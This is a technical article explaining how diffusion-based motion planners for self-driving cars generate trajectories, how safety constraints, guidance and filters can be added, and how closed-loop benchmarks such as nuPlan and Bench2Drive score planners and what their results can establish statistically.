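# Safety assurance of diffusion-based planners for autonomous driving

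## How a diffusion planner makes a plan, and why the plan needs a separate check

A motion planner is the software in a self-driving car that computes where the car should go over the next few seconds. Other software supplies the lanes, the route, the traffic lights, and the positions and recent movements of nearby road users. The planner outputs a trajectory, which is a list of future positions and headings for the ego vehicle (the car that the planner drives), and a controller converts that list into steering, throttle and braking. Because the scene keeps changing, the planner produces a new trajectory a fraction of a second later, so the car rarely gets far along any one of them.

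Engineers first wrote planners as rules, such as keeping to the lane centre, leaving a gap and stopping at red. Rules are easy to inspect but hard to extend to everything that happens on a road, so many groups now train neural networks on recordings of human drivers, an approach called imitation learning. Diffusion planners, a recent branch of this approach, start from random noise and remove it in steps, as many image generators do, until what remains resembles the human trajectories in their training data. The resemblance is often very close, but it does not guarantee that a given plan is safe.

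*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such system, Diffusion Planner. Its input is the past two seconds of movement of up to 32 neighbouring vehicles, up to 70 lanes and the intended route, all within 100 metres of the car. Its output is eight seconds of motion as 80 points, ten per second, each with a position and a heading. The same network predicts the motion of the ten nearest vehicles over those eight seconds. It makes about 20 plans a second on one graphics card.

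### Why one average plan fails

Suppose a crate about a metre wide lies in the middle of a broad, empty road. Half of the recorded drivers passed it two metres to the left and half passed it two metres to the right. An imitation model that outputs a single sideways offset $y$, and whose training minimises the squared error, has an average error of

$$\tfrac12 (y-2)^2 + \tfrac12 (y+2)^2 = y^2 + 4,$$

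which is smallest at $y = 0$. The best single prediction drives straight into the crate, although every driver in the data missed it. Adding recordings does not help, because the mean of a million such passes is still zero.

Real imitation planners reduce this problem in various ways, such as proposing several candidate trajectories, but Zheng and colleagues argue that direct imitation is still not guaranteed to fit data in which drivers behave quite differently. In their comparison on a narrow turn, two strong planners of that type each proposed several candidates, most of them poor. They then repeatedly sampled plans from Diffusion Planner at an intersection, using the same starting position and no route information. The plans fell into distinct groups that turned left, turned right or went straight. When the route information was restored, the planner turned left as the route required.

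### Adding noise and taking it away

Write $x_0$ for a recorded trajectory, with all its points stacked into one long vector. Training mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$ drawn from a standard normal distribution:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon, \qquad \alpha_t = \sqrt{1-\sigma_t^2}.$$

The index $t$ runs from 0 to 1 and sets the noise level. At $t=0$ the trajectory is clean, and near $t=1$ hardly anything but noise remains. The network $\mu_\theta$ receives the noisy trajectory, the noise level and the scene $C$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ so that its output comes close to the clean trajectory:

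$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \mu_\theta(x_t, t, C) - x_0 \big\rVert^2 .$$

This is again a squared error, so the ideal output is an average, but now only over the clean trajectories that could have produced this particular $x_t$. Once the noise is low, $x_t$ already leans to one side of the crate, so the average no longer includes trajectories on the other side.

From the network's output one obtains the score, the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy trajectory:

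$$s_\theta(x_t,t,C) = \frac{\alpha_t\,\mu_\theta(x_t,t,C) - x_t}{\sigma_t^2} \approx \nabla_{x_t} \log q_t(x_t),$$

where $q_t$ is the distribution of noisy trajectories at level $t$. The formula follows from the normal distribution. If the clean trajectory were known, the gradient would be $(\alpha_t x_0 - x_t)/\sigma_t^2$, and averaging over the possible clean trajectories replaces $x_0$ by its mean, which is what the network estimates. The score points from the current noisy trajectory towards more probable ones.

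To make a plan, the sampler draws pure noise and follows the score down to $t=0$ with a numerical solver. In its simplest form, a step from noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$ estimates the clean trajectory, works out which noise that estimate implies, and puts back a smaller amount of it:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{x_t - \alpha_t \mu_\theta}{\sigma_t}, \qquad x_s = \alpha_s \mu_\theta + \sigma_s \hat\varepsilon .$$

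Some versions also add a little fresh noise at every step. Diffusion Planner takes ten steps.

The crate example shows how this avoids the average. There, the ideal network's estimate of the clean offset is $\mu = 2\tanh(2\alpha_t x_t/\sigma_t^2)$. For a noisy offset of 0.5 metres to the left, the estimate is 0.29 metres at $\sigma_t = 0.99$, not far from the useless mean of zero, but it rises to 0.98 metres at $\sigma_t = 0.9$ and 2.00 metres at $\sigma_t = 0.3$. Starting from 0.5 metres at $\sigma_t = 0.9$, a step down to $\sigma_t = 0.3$ moves the offset to 0.96 metres, and a last step to zero noise moves it to 2.00 metres, a clean pass on the left. Starting from 0.5 metres to the right leads to a clean pass 2.00 metres to the right.

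From a start very near the middle, at an offset of 0.005 metres, the same two steps end at 0.43 metres, which hits the crate. By direct calculation, about seven in a thousand starts at $\sigma_t = 0.9$ end within a metre of the centre. More steps shrink that share, and any real planner takes far more than two. Still, a few plans in this example collide even though the network is perfect and every recorded pass was safe.

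### Denoising steps and road time

A diffusion planner involves two kinds of time, and confusing them causes errors in safety arguments. Denoising time counts the steps that refine the noisy trajectory, and road time is the time that passes as the car drives the plan. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) uses $t$ for denoising time and $k$ for road time. Each denoising step changes all 80 points of the trajectory at once, so it refines the first and last seconds of the plan together. In Diffusion Planner, all ten steps take about 0.04 seconds, and the plan covers eight seconds.

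A safety guarantee can apply across denoising steps or across driving time. A method may prove that each denoising step leaves the trajectory inside some safe set, but the passenger cares whether a car that keeps its distance at second two still keeps it at second three. Ku and Lyu criticize some earlier methods for guaranteeing safety across denoising steps but not along the trajectory the car drives.

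### What training on good driving leaves out

The training loss contains no term for collisions. It measures how far a predicted trajectory is from a recorded one, regardless of direction. If a recorded driver passed a parked car with 40 centimetres to spare, a prediction 50 centimetres closer to the car has the same loss as one 50 centimetres farther away, even though the closer one hits the car.

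The recordings make this worse because they consist almost wholly of driving that ended well, so nothing in them marks where danger begins. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023), which studies generated designs for things like ship hulls and bicycle frames, compares the task to learning to separate two classes from examples of only one. In its experiments, a model trained on 30,000 valid ship hulls produced valid hulls only 6 per cent of the time. Valid and invalid designs often lie very close together, and a model that has learned from a finite sample gives some probability to invalid designs near the border. The same probably happens in driving, where a few centimetres can separate a tight pass from a collision, although the 6 per cent figure does not carry over because a hull has to meet a long list of requirements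 at once.

The plan also depends on chance. Two draws in the same scene can give different plans, which lets the planner pass on either side of the crate but also lets an occasional bad plan through. Zheng and colleagues reduce the spread by scaling down the noise during sampling, a setting called low temperature, but this does not remove the problem. At 20 plans a second, a car makes 72,000 plans an hour, so a fault that affects one plan in a million occurs about once in 14 hours of driving. Most of these faulty plans would do no harm, because a new plan arrives 50 milliseconds later. A fault caused by the scene rather than the noise is more serious, because it is likely to recur in the plans that follow.

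Unusual scenes produce faults of that kind. Zheng and colleagues report that their planner handles large sideways movements poorly, mostly because the training data consist mainly of driving straight ahead, with few lane changes or avoidance manoeuvres. An emergency may require such a manoeuvre. To help the network recover from small departures from the data, they also shift the car slightly from its recorded position during training and interpolate a path back. Without this step, the planner's score in closed-loop simulation, where its own plans move the car, fell from 89.19 to 76.53 out of 100.

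With an existing post-processing module attached, Diffusion Planner scored slightly above a replay of the human drivers' own trajectories on one standard test. But a planner can have a high average score over many scenes and still crash in a few of them, and no step in the sampling procedure limits how bad the worst plan can be. Ku and Lyu call this gap between strong average performance and missing worst-case guarantees a central barrier to using such planners where safety is at stake.

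### Whether more data would be enough

Recording more driving data does not by itself eliminate violations, according to *Integration Matters* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites as evidence an experiment in *Don't be so Negative! Score-based Generative Modeling with Oracle-assisted Guidance* (Naderiparizi, Liang and colleagues, 2024).

The experiment used points in a plane rather than driving data. The training points were spread evenly over the permitted squares of a checkerboard, and a generated point that landed on a forbidden square counted as a violation. A small diffusion model trained on 1,000 points produced a fair number of violations. The team then trained more models on progressively larger sets, up to a million points. All of them broke the rule markedly more often than the 1,000-point model did after one round of correction, in which a classifier that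 had learned from that model's bad samples steered sampling away from forbidden squares.

Training the small model for much longer was one way to cut violations without any such correction. It worked because the model overfitted, drifting towards reproducing its training points and fitting held-out points less well. A planner that could only replay recorded trajectories would break few rules in the recorded scenes but be of little use in a new one. Some violations seem unavoidable if the model is to generalise.

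The checkerboard is a toy example, and a hard one because its edges are perfectly sharp and neural networks tend to smooth them. It supports the claim that a thousandfold increase in data does not necessarily eliminate violations. It does not show how fast the violation rate falls with more data, how much a larger network would change the result, or how either would affect a driving model.

Traffic models trained on real scenes still generate violations. Naderiparizi and colleagues trained a diffusion model to place 12 vehicles on a road map, without modelling their movement. Of the generated scenes, 29.3 per cent broke the rules, nearly always because two vehicles overlapped. On a public dataset with lighter traffic, the figure was 13.6 per cent. These rates are high partly because a single overlap among a dozen vehicles makes the whole scene count as a violation. Liang and colleagues tested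 a task closer to planning. Their baseline model received one second of recorded movement at a motorway-style merge and generated the next three seconds for every vehicle. It had an off-road rate of 9.03 per cent and a collision rate of 0.42 per cent, while the recorded trajectories scored zero on both. Nobody drove these predictions, so the rates describe the model's samples, not actual crashes.

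### Constraints, penalties and multipliers

A check needs a precise definition of a violation, which a constraint function $g(x)$ provides. The function is zero or negative when the plan $x$ respects a limit and positive when the plan breaks it. If the ego vehicle must keep at least one metre from everything, $g(x)$ can be one metre minus the smallest clearance along the plan. A clearance of 1.5 metres then gives $-0.5$, and 0.3 metres gives $0.7$. Many papers use a clipped version, $\max(0, g(x))$, which is zero for every permitted plan and otherwise measures the size of the violation.

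A penalty is a violation measure multiplied by a weight and added to whatever the system already minimises. The designer chooses the weight in advance. Regenwetter and colleagues describe the common form, a training loss plus a fixed weight times a term that a classifier of invalid designs supplies. The trouble lies in the choice of the weight. Suppose the ego vehicle has to pass a parked car, comfort and progress favour a clearance of $p$ metres, and the limit is one metre. Minimising

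$$(x-p)^2 + \lambda\,(1-x)$$

over the clearance $x$ gives $x = p + \lambda/2$. With $p=0.4$, a weight of 0.6 leaves the car at 0.7 metres, still too close, and a weight of 1.2 puts it exactly at one metre. In a scene where $p=0.8$ the same 1.2 pushes the car out to 1.4 metres, further than the limit asks and perhaps into the next lane. No single weight suits both scenes.

A Lagrange multiplier is that same weight, $\lambda \ge 0$, except that the algorithm finds its value. A rule called the dual update raises $\lambda$ while the plan breaks the limit and lowers it when there is slack. In the example, $\lambda$ would settle at 1.2 in the scene with $p=0.4$ and at 0.4 in the scene with $p=0.8$. If comfort alone already led to 1.5 metres, $\lambda$ would fall to zero and the constraint would have no effect. The Lagrangian is the sum of the original objective and the weighted constraint function.

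The last distinction, between constraints in expectation and per-sample constraints, determines what a safety claim covers. A constraint in expectation requires only that the average over the planner's random plans respects the limit, $\mathbb{E}[g(x)] \le 0$. A per-sample constraint requires $g(x) \le 0$ for every plan. For example, let $g$ be a required clearance of 1 metre minus the actual clearance. If nine plans have a clearance of 1.5 metres and a tenth touches the other car, $g$ is $-0.5$ for each of the nine and $+1$ for the tenth. The average is $-0.35$, so the constraint in expectation holds despite the contact. Clipping $g$ at zero prevents the good plans from offsetting the bad one, but the same ten plans pass again if the designer tolerates an average violation of 0.1.

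### Where a check can act

Engineers can build the check into training by adding a penalty or multiplier term to the loss, so that the finished network generates fewer violations. This adds little computation while the car is driving, but it only makes violations less likely and doesn't guarantee that the next plan will be free of them. Liang and colleagues also note that many such methods measure violations on recorded trajectories with noise added. When the noise is slight, these trajectories are still nearly safe, so the penalty almost vanishes. The half-finished trajectories that occur during sampling are often less safe, and the network has had little training in correcting them.

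A check during sampling acts on those half-finished trajectories. The most common form is guidance, which adds the gradient of a penalty to the score at each denoising step. It needs no retraining and responds to the current scene. Its strength is hard to set, because weak guidance leaves violations in place and strong guidance can push the trajectory into regions where the learned score is unreliable. A car has time for only a few denoising steps, and Liang and colleagues find that this makes the problem worse, since each correction has to be larger.

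A filter on the output alters or rejects the finished plan. Some filters adjust the car's speed or steering so that a safety margin, which control theorists call a barrier function, cannot shrink below zero. The crudest filter draws many plans in parallel and throws away those that break a rule. Naderiparizi and colleagues show that if a fraction $\epsilon$ of plans fail, $\log\delta/\log\epsilon$ draws keep the chance that none survives below $\delta$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a one-in-a-billion chance that every plan fails, that is about 30 plans. In a scene so difficult that 99 per cent of plans fail, it is over 2,000, so rejection takes the most computation in the scenes where it is most needed.

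A separate system can also do the check, monitoring the plan and switching to a backup manoeuvre when it predicts a collision. The backup is often emergency braking, which Ku and Lyu note can itself be hazardous in dense traffic. The advantage of a separate system is that the safety argument depends on the backup and on the forecast of what other road users will do, with no assumption about the neural network that made the plan. This is true only if the forecast doesn't come from the planner. Diffusion Planner predicts its neighbours' paths and its own in the same pass, so a monitor that used those predictions would miss a collision wherever the planner had mispredicted the other car's path.

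## How closed-loop tests score a planner

Engineers judge any check they add to a planner mostly by letting the planner drive in simulation. Most published scores come from two benchmarks, nuPlan and Bench2Drive. Each is a fixed set of simulated drives, scored out of 100 by the same rule for every planner.

### Open loop and closed loop

In a closed-loop test, the car moves according to the planner's plan, and the planner has to plan again from wherever the car ends up. An open-loop test instead steps through a recorded drive and measures how far the planner's plan at each moment lies from the path the human driver took. The car moves along the human's path regardless of the plan.

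Small errors add up only in closed loop. Suppose a planner steers one centimetre too far left each time it replans, ten times a second. An open-loop test puts the car back on the recorded path before every plan, so it never measures more than one centimetre of error. In closed loop the car's offset $e$ from its intended path follows

$$e_{k+1} = (1+a)\,e_k + b, \qquad b = 1\text{ cm},$$

where $a$ describes how the planner reacts to being off course already. If it does not react ($a=0$), the car is 1.5 metres off after 15 seconds, enough to cross a lane marking. If each new plan removes a tenth of the offset ($a=-0.1$), the offset never exceeds 10 centimetres. If being off course makes the next plan slightly worse ($a=0.02$), the car ends up more than nine metres away. Imitation planners risk this last case because recorded drivers are seldom off course, so the network gets little practice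 in returning. The shifted starting positions in Diffusion Planner's training supply some of that practice.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues trained a small network that received only the lane centre line and the car's own recent motion, with no information about other road users. It had the best open-loop score in their comparison, 86 out of 100, but scored 50 in closed loop. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, which simulates 15 candidate trajectories and drives the best one, scored 42 in open loop and 93 in closed loop.

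### nuPlan

nuPlan starts each test from a real moment in traffic. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe its source material, 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The simulator places the ego vehicle where the recorded car was and lets the planner drive for 15 seconds. The planner gets a detailed map and nearly exact positions for everything around it, so the test leaves out most errors of perception. When Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to those positions, at a level they estimated from on-board detection, one learned planner's score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64.

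Researchers usually report results on a fixed selection of scenarios. Val14, which Dauner and colleagues assembled, has 1,118 scenarios, with up to 100 from each of 14 types, such as lane changes, left turns and waiting for pedestrians. *LHPF* (2024) counts 1,090 because it drops scenarios that fail to start with reactive traffic, so two Val14 averages may not cover exactly the same scenarios. In the results of Zheng and colleagues, PDM-Closed scores 90.05 on Test14 and 65.08 on the more difficult Test14-hard, and even a replay of the human's drive drops from 94.03 to 85.96.

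The score for one scenario is

$$\text{score} = \Big(\prod_i m_i\Big)\times\frac{5\,T + 5\,P + 4\,V + 2\,C}{16}.$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the ego vehicle's time to collision always stays above a threshold, $P$ is progress relative to the human driver, $V$ is compliance with the speed limit and $C$ is comfort. The multipliers $m_i$ cover collisions, leaving the road, driving against traffic and failing to make progress. An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian sets the score to zero, and hitting a single object, such as a traffic cone, halves it. The planner is at fault if the ego vehicle hits something stopped or ahead of it, or hits a car in the next lane while changing lanes, but not if another car hits it from behind.

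The benchmark then averages the scores of all scenarios, which combines crashes and much smaller faults in one number. Breaking a comfort limit takes 12.5 points off an otherwise perfect drive, so eight such drives lower the average as much as one drive that scores zero because the car hits a pedestrian. Diffusion Planner's average of 89.87 on Val14 could include anywhere from 0 to 113 scenarios with a score of zero. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a variant of the benchmark, therefore also reports the share of scenarios with a score above zero.

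A high average score can hide collisions. The winning entry in the 2023 nuPlan challenge, an early version of a planner by Dauner and colleagues, scored 0.928 in closed-loop tests with replayed traffic, and its collision multiplier averaged 0.988. An at-fault collision reduces a scenario's multiplier to 0 or 0.5, so at least 1.2 per cent of the scenarios contained one. That is at least one for every 21 minutes of simulated driving.

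### Replayed and reactive traffic

nuPlan can move the other vehicles in two ways. In non-reactive mode they follow their recorded tracks whatever the ego vehicle does, so a car that brakes earlier than the human did may be hit from behind. In reactive mode each vehicle follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for keeping a gap:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \Big(\frac{v}{v_0}\Big)^{\delta} - \Big(\frac{s^*}{s}\Big)^2\right].$$

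The vehicle accelerates towards its target speed $v_0$, where $a$ is here the acceleration limit. It reduces its acceleration as the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead shrinks towards the safety margin $s^*$. The exponent $\delta$ sets how sharply acceleration falls near the target speed. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements in both modes.

Neither replayed traffic nor traffic driven by the IDM rule is very realistic. Dauner and colleagues call the replayed vehicles excessively aggressive because they ignore the ego vehicle, and the IDM vehicles unrealistically passive because they keep strictly to the lane centre. They also note that if a planner drives faster than the recorded human, objects appear abruptly in front of the car. IDM has no natural way to handle merging, where two drivers settle who goes first, although merging is one of the situations where a safety check matters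 most. Karnchanachari and colleagues note that a planner that uses IDM may have an unfair advantage in IDM traffic.

Zheng and colleagues report the following Val14 scores, except for the last row, which comes from *KnowDiffuser* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026). KnowDiffuser uses a language model to choose a manoeuvre and a diffusion model to turn it into a trajectory.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
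|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human's drive | 93.53 | 80.32 |
| IDM | 75.60 | 77.33 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 |
| Diffusion Planner with post-processing | 94.26 | 92.90 |
| KnowDiffuser | 87.50 | 81.25 |

The first row scores a recording of a human driver, which cannot respond when simulated cars behave differently from the real ones. This probably explains most of its drop to 80.32 in reactive traffic, and it means a planner can beat this score without driving better than a human. PDM-Closed is a more informative comparison, and it outscores the plain diffusion planners in both modes. *CaRL* (2025), a learned planner without diffusion that was trained with simple rewards, reached 93.87 with replayed traffic and 93.12 with reactive traffic.

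### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders camera images and moves the surrounding traffic in response to the ego vehicle. Bench2Drive can therefore test end-to-end models, which go from sensor data to a trajectory without separate perception software. It has 220 routes in 12 towns under 23 weather conditions, according to *BLUE* (2026). Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous situation, such as a car cutting in. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, with five routes for each.

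The driving score averages over routes:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_{j} p_{ij},$$

where $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty factor for one infraction. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, list factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes in time without any infraction. A planner that hit one vehicle on every route and always reached the end would have a driving score of 60 and a success rate of zero.

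In *DiffRefiner*, Yin, Ju and colleagues (2026) report one of the highest published results for a diffusion planner, with a driving score of 87.1 and a success rate of 71.4 per cent (157 of 220 routes). Their model adjusts 20 template trajectories to the scene and then refines them by diffusion. For the average score to reach 87.1, the 63 failed routes must have averaged about 55 points, roughly what remains after one collision with a vehicle or after driving half the route. In the same comparison, PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state, had a driving score of 97.0 and a success rate of 92.3 per cent.

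*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a driving score of 77.90 and a success rate of 55.00 per cent for a model that uses diffusion to generate control actions. SparseDriveV2, which picks from a fixed set of trajectories without diffusion, has a driving score of 89.15 and a success rate of 70.00 per cent. Its driving score is higher than DiffRefiner's, and its success rate is slightly lower. Scores also depend on the protocol. Wang and colleagues note that Hydra-NeXt scores 73.86 under Bench2Drive's rules and 65.89 under the original CARLA rules, which also penalise slow driving.

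Some of a Bench2Drive score can come from the test software rather than from the model. The default controller computes one steering angle from the model's planned path and another towards the next point on the route. It uses the second whenever that angle is smaller or the tracking error is large. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) switched this substitution off on a ten-route subset. The driving score of UniAD, a widely cited model, fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its success rate from 30 per cent to zero, while a similar model, VAD, barely changed. A dummy planner that ignored the cameras and drove towards the route points at five metres a second scored 48.57. Ten routes is a small sample, but a fall of 34 points is hard to attribute to chance. Neither UniAD nor VAD is a diffusion planner. The controller could also override any safety filter that works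 by changing the steering.

They found a separate fault in Bench2Drive's comfort score. Across eight models, the score correlated at 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still.

### Why NAVSIM is not fully closed-loop

NAVSIM, a third common benchmark, uses recorded sensor data from real roads. The planner plans once, and the simulator drives that plan for four seconds against replayed traffic. The score is the product of a collision term, a road-boundary term and a weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM's first version as open-loop evaluation with simulation-based metrics, because the planner gets no feedback from its own driving. The second version adds a stage in which the planner plans again from synthetic images that depend on where its first plan led. This tests whether the planner can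 recover from one error, but not how errors build up. DiffRefiner scores 87.4 on the second version, and the recorded human drivers score 90.3.

### What 220 routes can show

Suppose a planner succeeds on 75 per cent of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. If the routes were independent draws from a larger population, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{220}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 points, and a 95 per cent interval would run from about 69 to 81 per cent. The routes are probably not independent, since a planner that merges badly will tend to fail several merging routes. If the five routes of each kind always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 44 independent results and the standard error would be 6.5 points.

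Many claimed improvements are smaller than this. Yin and colleagues report that DiffRefiner's success rate is 2.3 points above that of the previous best, HiP-AD, which amounts to 157 routes against 152. Both models drove the same routes, so a route-by-route comparison could detect a smaller difference than the standard error suggests. But even if DiffRefiner passed the same 152 routes and five more, a sign test would give a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5$, about 6 per cent, for a split at least that lopsided between two equally good planners. Results for single skills are weaker evidence still. DiffRefiner's success rate for giving way is 50 per cent, and the published rates for that skill are all multiples of ten, which fits a group of only ten routes.

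Val14 is larger, with 1,118 scenarios. For a score near 90, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.9 points. Diffusion Planner with post-processing scores 0.73 points higher than the replayed human drive, a gap smaller than that limit.

The calculation for collisions is different, because a safe planner should have none. If the true collision rate per scenario is $p$, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ independent scenarios is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible:

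$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A planner that drove all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a collision could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a collision rate as high as 1.4 per cent per route. The routes total about 33 kilometres, or 20 miles, so a collision-free run would rule out only rates above about one collision in seven miles. Police in the United States record roughly six million crashes a year over about three trillion vehicle miles, or about two per million miles. Showing a lower rate at the same confidence would take about 1.5 million miles without a crash, or 16 million Bench2Drive routes. Showing a death rate below the US figure of a little over one per 100 million miles would take around 240 million miles without a death.

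The per-mile comparison is harsh because every Bench2Drive route contains a danger that a driver may meet only once in many miles. A fairer estimate multiplies how often each kind of danger arises on real roads by how often the planner fails to handle it, then adds up the products. Bench2Drive measures only the failure rates. For example, if cars cut in dangerously once every 1,000 miles, a planner would stay below two cut-in crashes per million miles only if it crashed in fewer than one in 500 of those cut-ins. Confirming that would take about 1,500 cut-ins without a collision, and Bench2Drive has five routes for each kind of danger.

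Closed-loop tests are better at exposing faults than at ruling them out. A planner that collides on 20 of 220 routes clearly has a problem, and a safety method that reduces the collisions to five on the same routes has probably fixed some of it.

### Repeated runs, other tests and real roads

Wang and colleagues say that closed-loop tests vary a good deal from run to run. Diffusion planners add to this variation because they start from random noise. Many papers still give one score without a spread. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a success rate of 71.97 per cent, which does not correspond to a whole number of the 220 routes, so it is probably an average over several runs. Even a planner that uses fixed rules gets different scores in different papers. IDM scores 75.60 on Val14 with replayed traffic in Zheng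 and colleagues' table and 77.02 in that of Ding and colleagues.

Repeating the test on the same routes does not remove the sampling error that comes from the choice of routes. If a planner always passes 150 routes, always fails 50 and passes the other 20 half the time, its success rate varies by only about one percentage point between runs. That rate would look stable but still be a poor guide to performance on another set of routes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning* also notes that models see Bench2Drive's towns during training, so the benchmark does not test driving in an unfamiliar place.

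Wang and colleagues compared eight methods' scores on two kinds of test, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, and found a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for NAVSIM's measure of progress along the route but 0.45 for its collision term, which is too weak to distinguish from no relation with only eight methods. SafeDrive had the best collision score but ranked fifth in driving score, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overcautious driving. A method chosen for its overall score may therefore be the one that makes the most progress rather than the one that collides least.

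A change of setting can also reorder planners. Zheng and colleagues ran nuPlan's simulator on 200 hours of data from delivery vehicles, which often use bicycle lanes. PDM-Closed, which chooses among candidates by a method close to nuPlan's scoring rule, scored 80.95 there, against 92.84 on Val14. IDM scored about 75 on both. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) tries to get past such specialisation by testing a single planner with the same weights on six benchmarks, including AlpaSim, a simulator with photorealistic camera images. KE:SAI reports that the planner performs about as well as the best comparable planner on each.

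These comparisons are all between two simulations, or between a simulation and a replayed recording. They do not test whether a planner with a higher score has fewer crashes on real roads, and two simulators would agree if they misrepresented traffic in the same way.

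## Diffusion Planner and its fixed-weight safety penalties

Much of the later safety work starts from Diffusion Planner, which Zheng and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025. Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving cars, distributes models trained with a modified copy of the planner's code, according to the *diffusion planner* model page on Hugging Face. To make the planner safer, Zheng and colleagues propose guidance, with penalty weights that the designer sets by hand.

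### The plan and the forecast in one array

Diffusion Planner represents the ego vehicle's plan and the neighbours' forecast trajectories as rows of one array. It denoises all the rows together, with a network that lets each row depend on the others. If the ego vehicle plans to merge, the model can forecast that the car behind will slow down. Zheng and colleagues get this behaviour from the ordinary training loss, with no extra term for interaction.

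Diffusion Planner fixes every vehicle's current position and heading at the start of that vehicle's trajectory, but leaves out the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and turning rate. Adding these inputs lowered its Test14 score from 89.19 to 78.65. The paper suggests that they may lead the network to learn a shortcut in training, a problem earlier work on imitation planners had also found.

A linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller, then follows the plan. It chooses steering and acceleration to keep the car close to the planned points while limiting control effort. The car's actual path still differs somewhat from the plan, and Zheng and colleagues list this gap among their limitations. A penalty on the plan therefore affects the driven path only indirectly.

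### How guidance changes a denoising step

Let $\mathcal{E}(x_0)$ be a penalty on a clean trajectory and $w$ its weight. Zheng and colleagues fold the weight into the penalty, but writing it separately shows what the designer has to choose. Guidance aims to sample from

$$p_0(x_0) \propto q_0(x_0)\, e^{-w\,\mathcal{E}(x_0)},$$

where $q_0$ is the distribution that the planner learned. This reweights the plans the planner already makes. Suppose one plan in ten collides, with $w\mathcal{E}=3$, and the others have no penalty. Perfect guidance would cut collisions to $0.1e^{-3}/(0.1e^{-3}+0.9)$, about one plan in 180. Doubling the weight gives about one in 3,600, which at 20 plans a second is still one every three minutes. No finite weight brings the rate to zero, so guidance certifies no limit even in this ideal form.

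The sampler works with noisy trajectories, so it needs the gradient of the penalty at each noise level. The exact version requires an average over all the clean trajectories that could lie behind $x_t$, which is too costly to compute. Zheng and colleagues use a shortcut called diffusion posterior sampling, which evaluates the penalty at the network's single estimate of the clean trajectory:

$$\tilde s(x_t,t) = s_\theta(x_t,t,C) - w\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\mathcal{E}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,t,C)\big).$$

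At each denoising step, the network estimates the clean trajectory and the software computes the penalty on that estimate. Backpropagation through the network gives the penalty's gradient with respect to the noisy trajectory. The sampler subtracts this gradient from the score and takes its usual step.

The shortcut is inaccurate when the noise is high. In the crate example, a noisy offset of 0.5 metres at $\sigma_t=0.99$ gives an estimate of 0.29 metres, which is a collision. Every recorded driver passed two metres clear, so the penalty responds to a crash that no plausible plan contains. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes such approximations as typically reliable only near the end of denoising.

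A fixed weight also has a different effect at each noise level. Putting the guided score into the formula that links the score to the clean estimate gives

$$\tilde\mu = \mu_\theta - w\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\mathcal{E}.$$

The factor $\sigma_t^2/\alpha_t$ is 1.86 at $\sigma_t=0.9$ and 0.094 at $\sigma_t=0.3$, so the same guidance gradient moves the estimate about 20 times as far at the noisier level, where the estimate is less reliable.

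The gradient can also vanish. Once the crate example reaches $\sigma_t=0.3$, the ideal network estimates 2.00 metres for any noisy offset near 0.96. The gradient is therefore practically zero, and guidance cannot widen the pass to 2.5 metres. Real drivers vary more than the two groups in this example, so guidance can have some effect, but it can still do little to produce manoeuvres that are missing from the training data.

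### The penalties

The collision penalty uses the signed distance $D$ between the ego vehicle's bounding box and a neighbour's at the same moment of road time. The distance is negative when the boxes overlap. Over all neighbours $m$ and future points $k$,

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{\omega_c}\left[\frac{\sum_{m,k}\mathbb{1}_{D>0}\,\Psi(u)}{\sum_{m,k}\mathbb{1}_{D>0}+\text{eps}} + \frac{\sum_{m,k}\mathbb{1}_{D<0}\,\Psi(u)}{\sum_{m,k}\mathbb{1}_{D<0}+\text{eps}}\right],$$

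$$u=\omega_c\max\!\Big(1-\frac{D}{r},\,0\Big),\qquad \Psi(x)=e^x-x.$$

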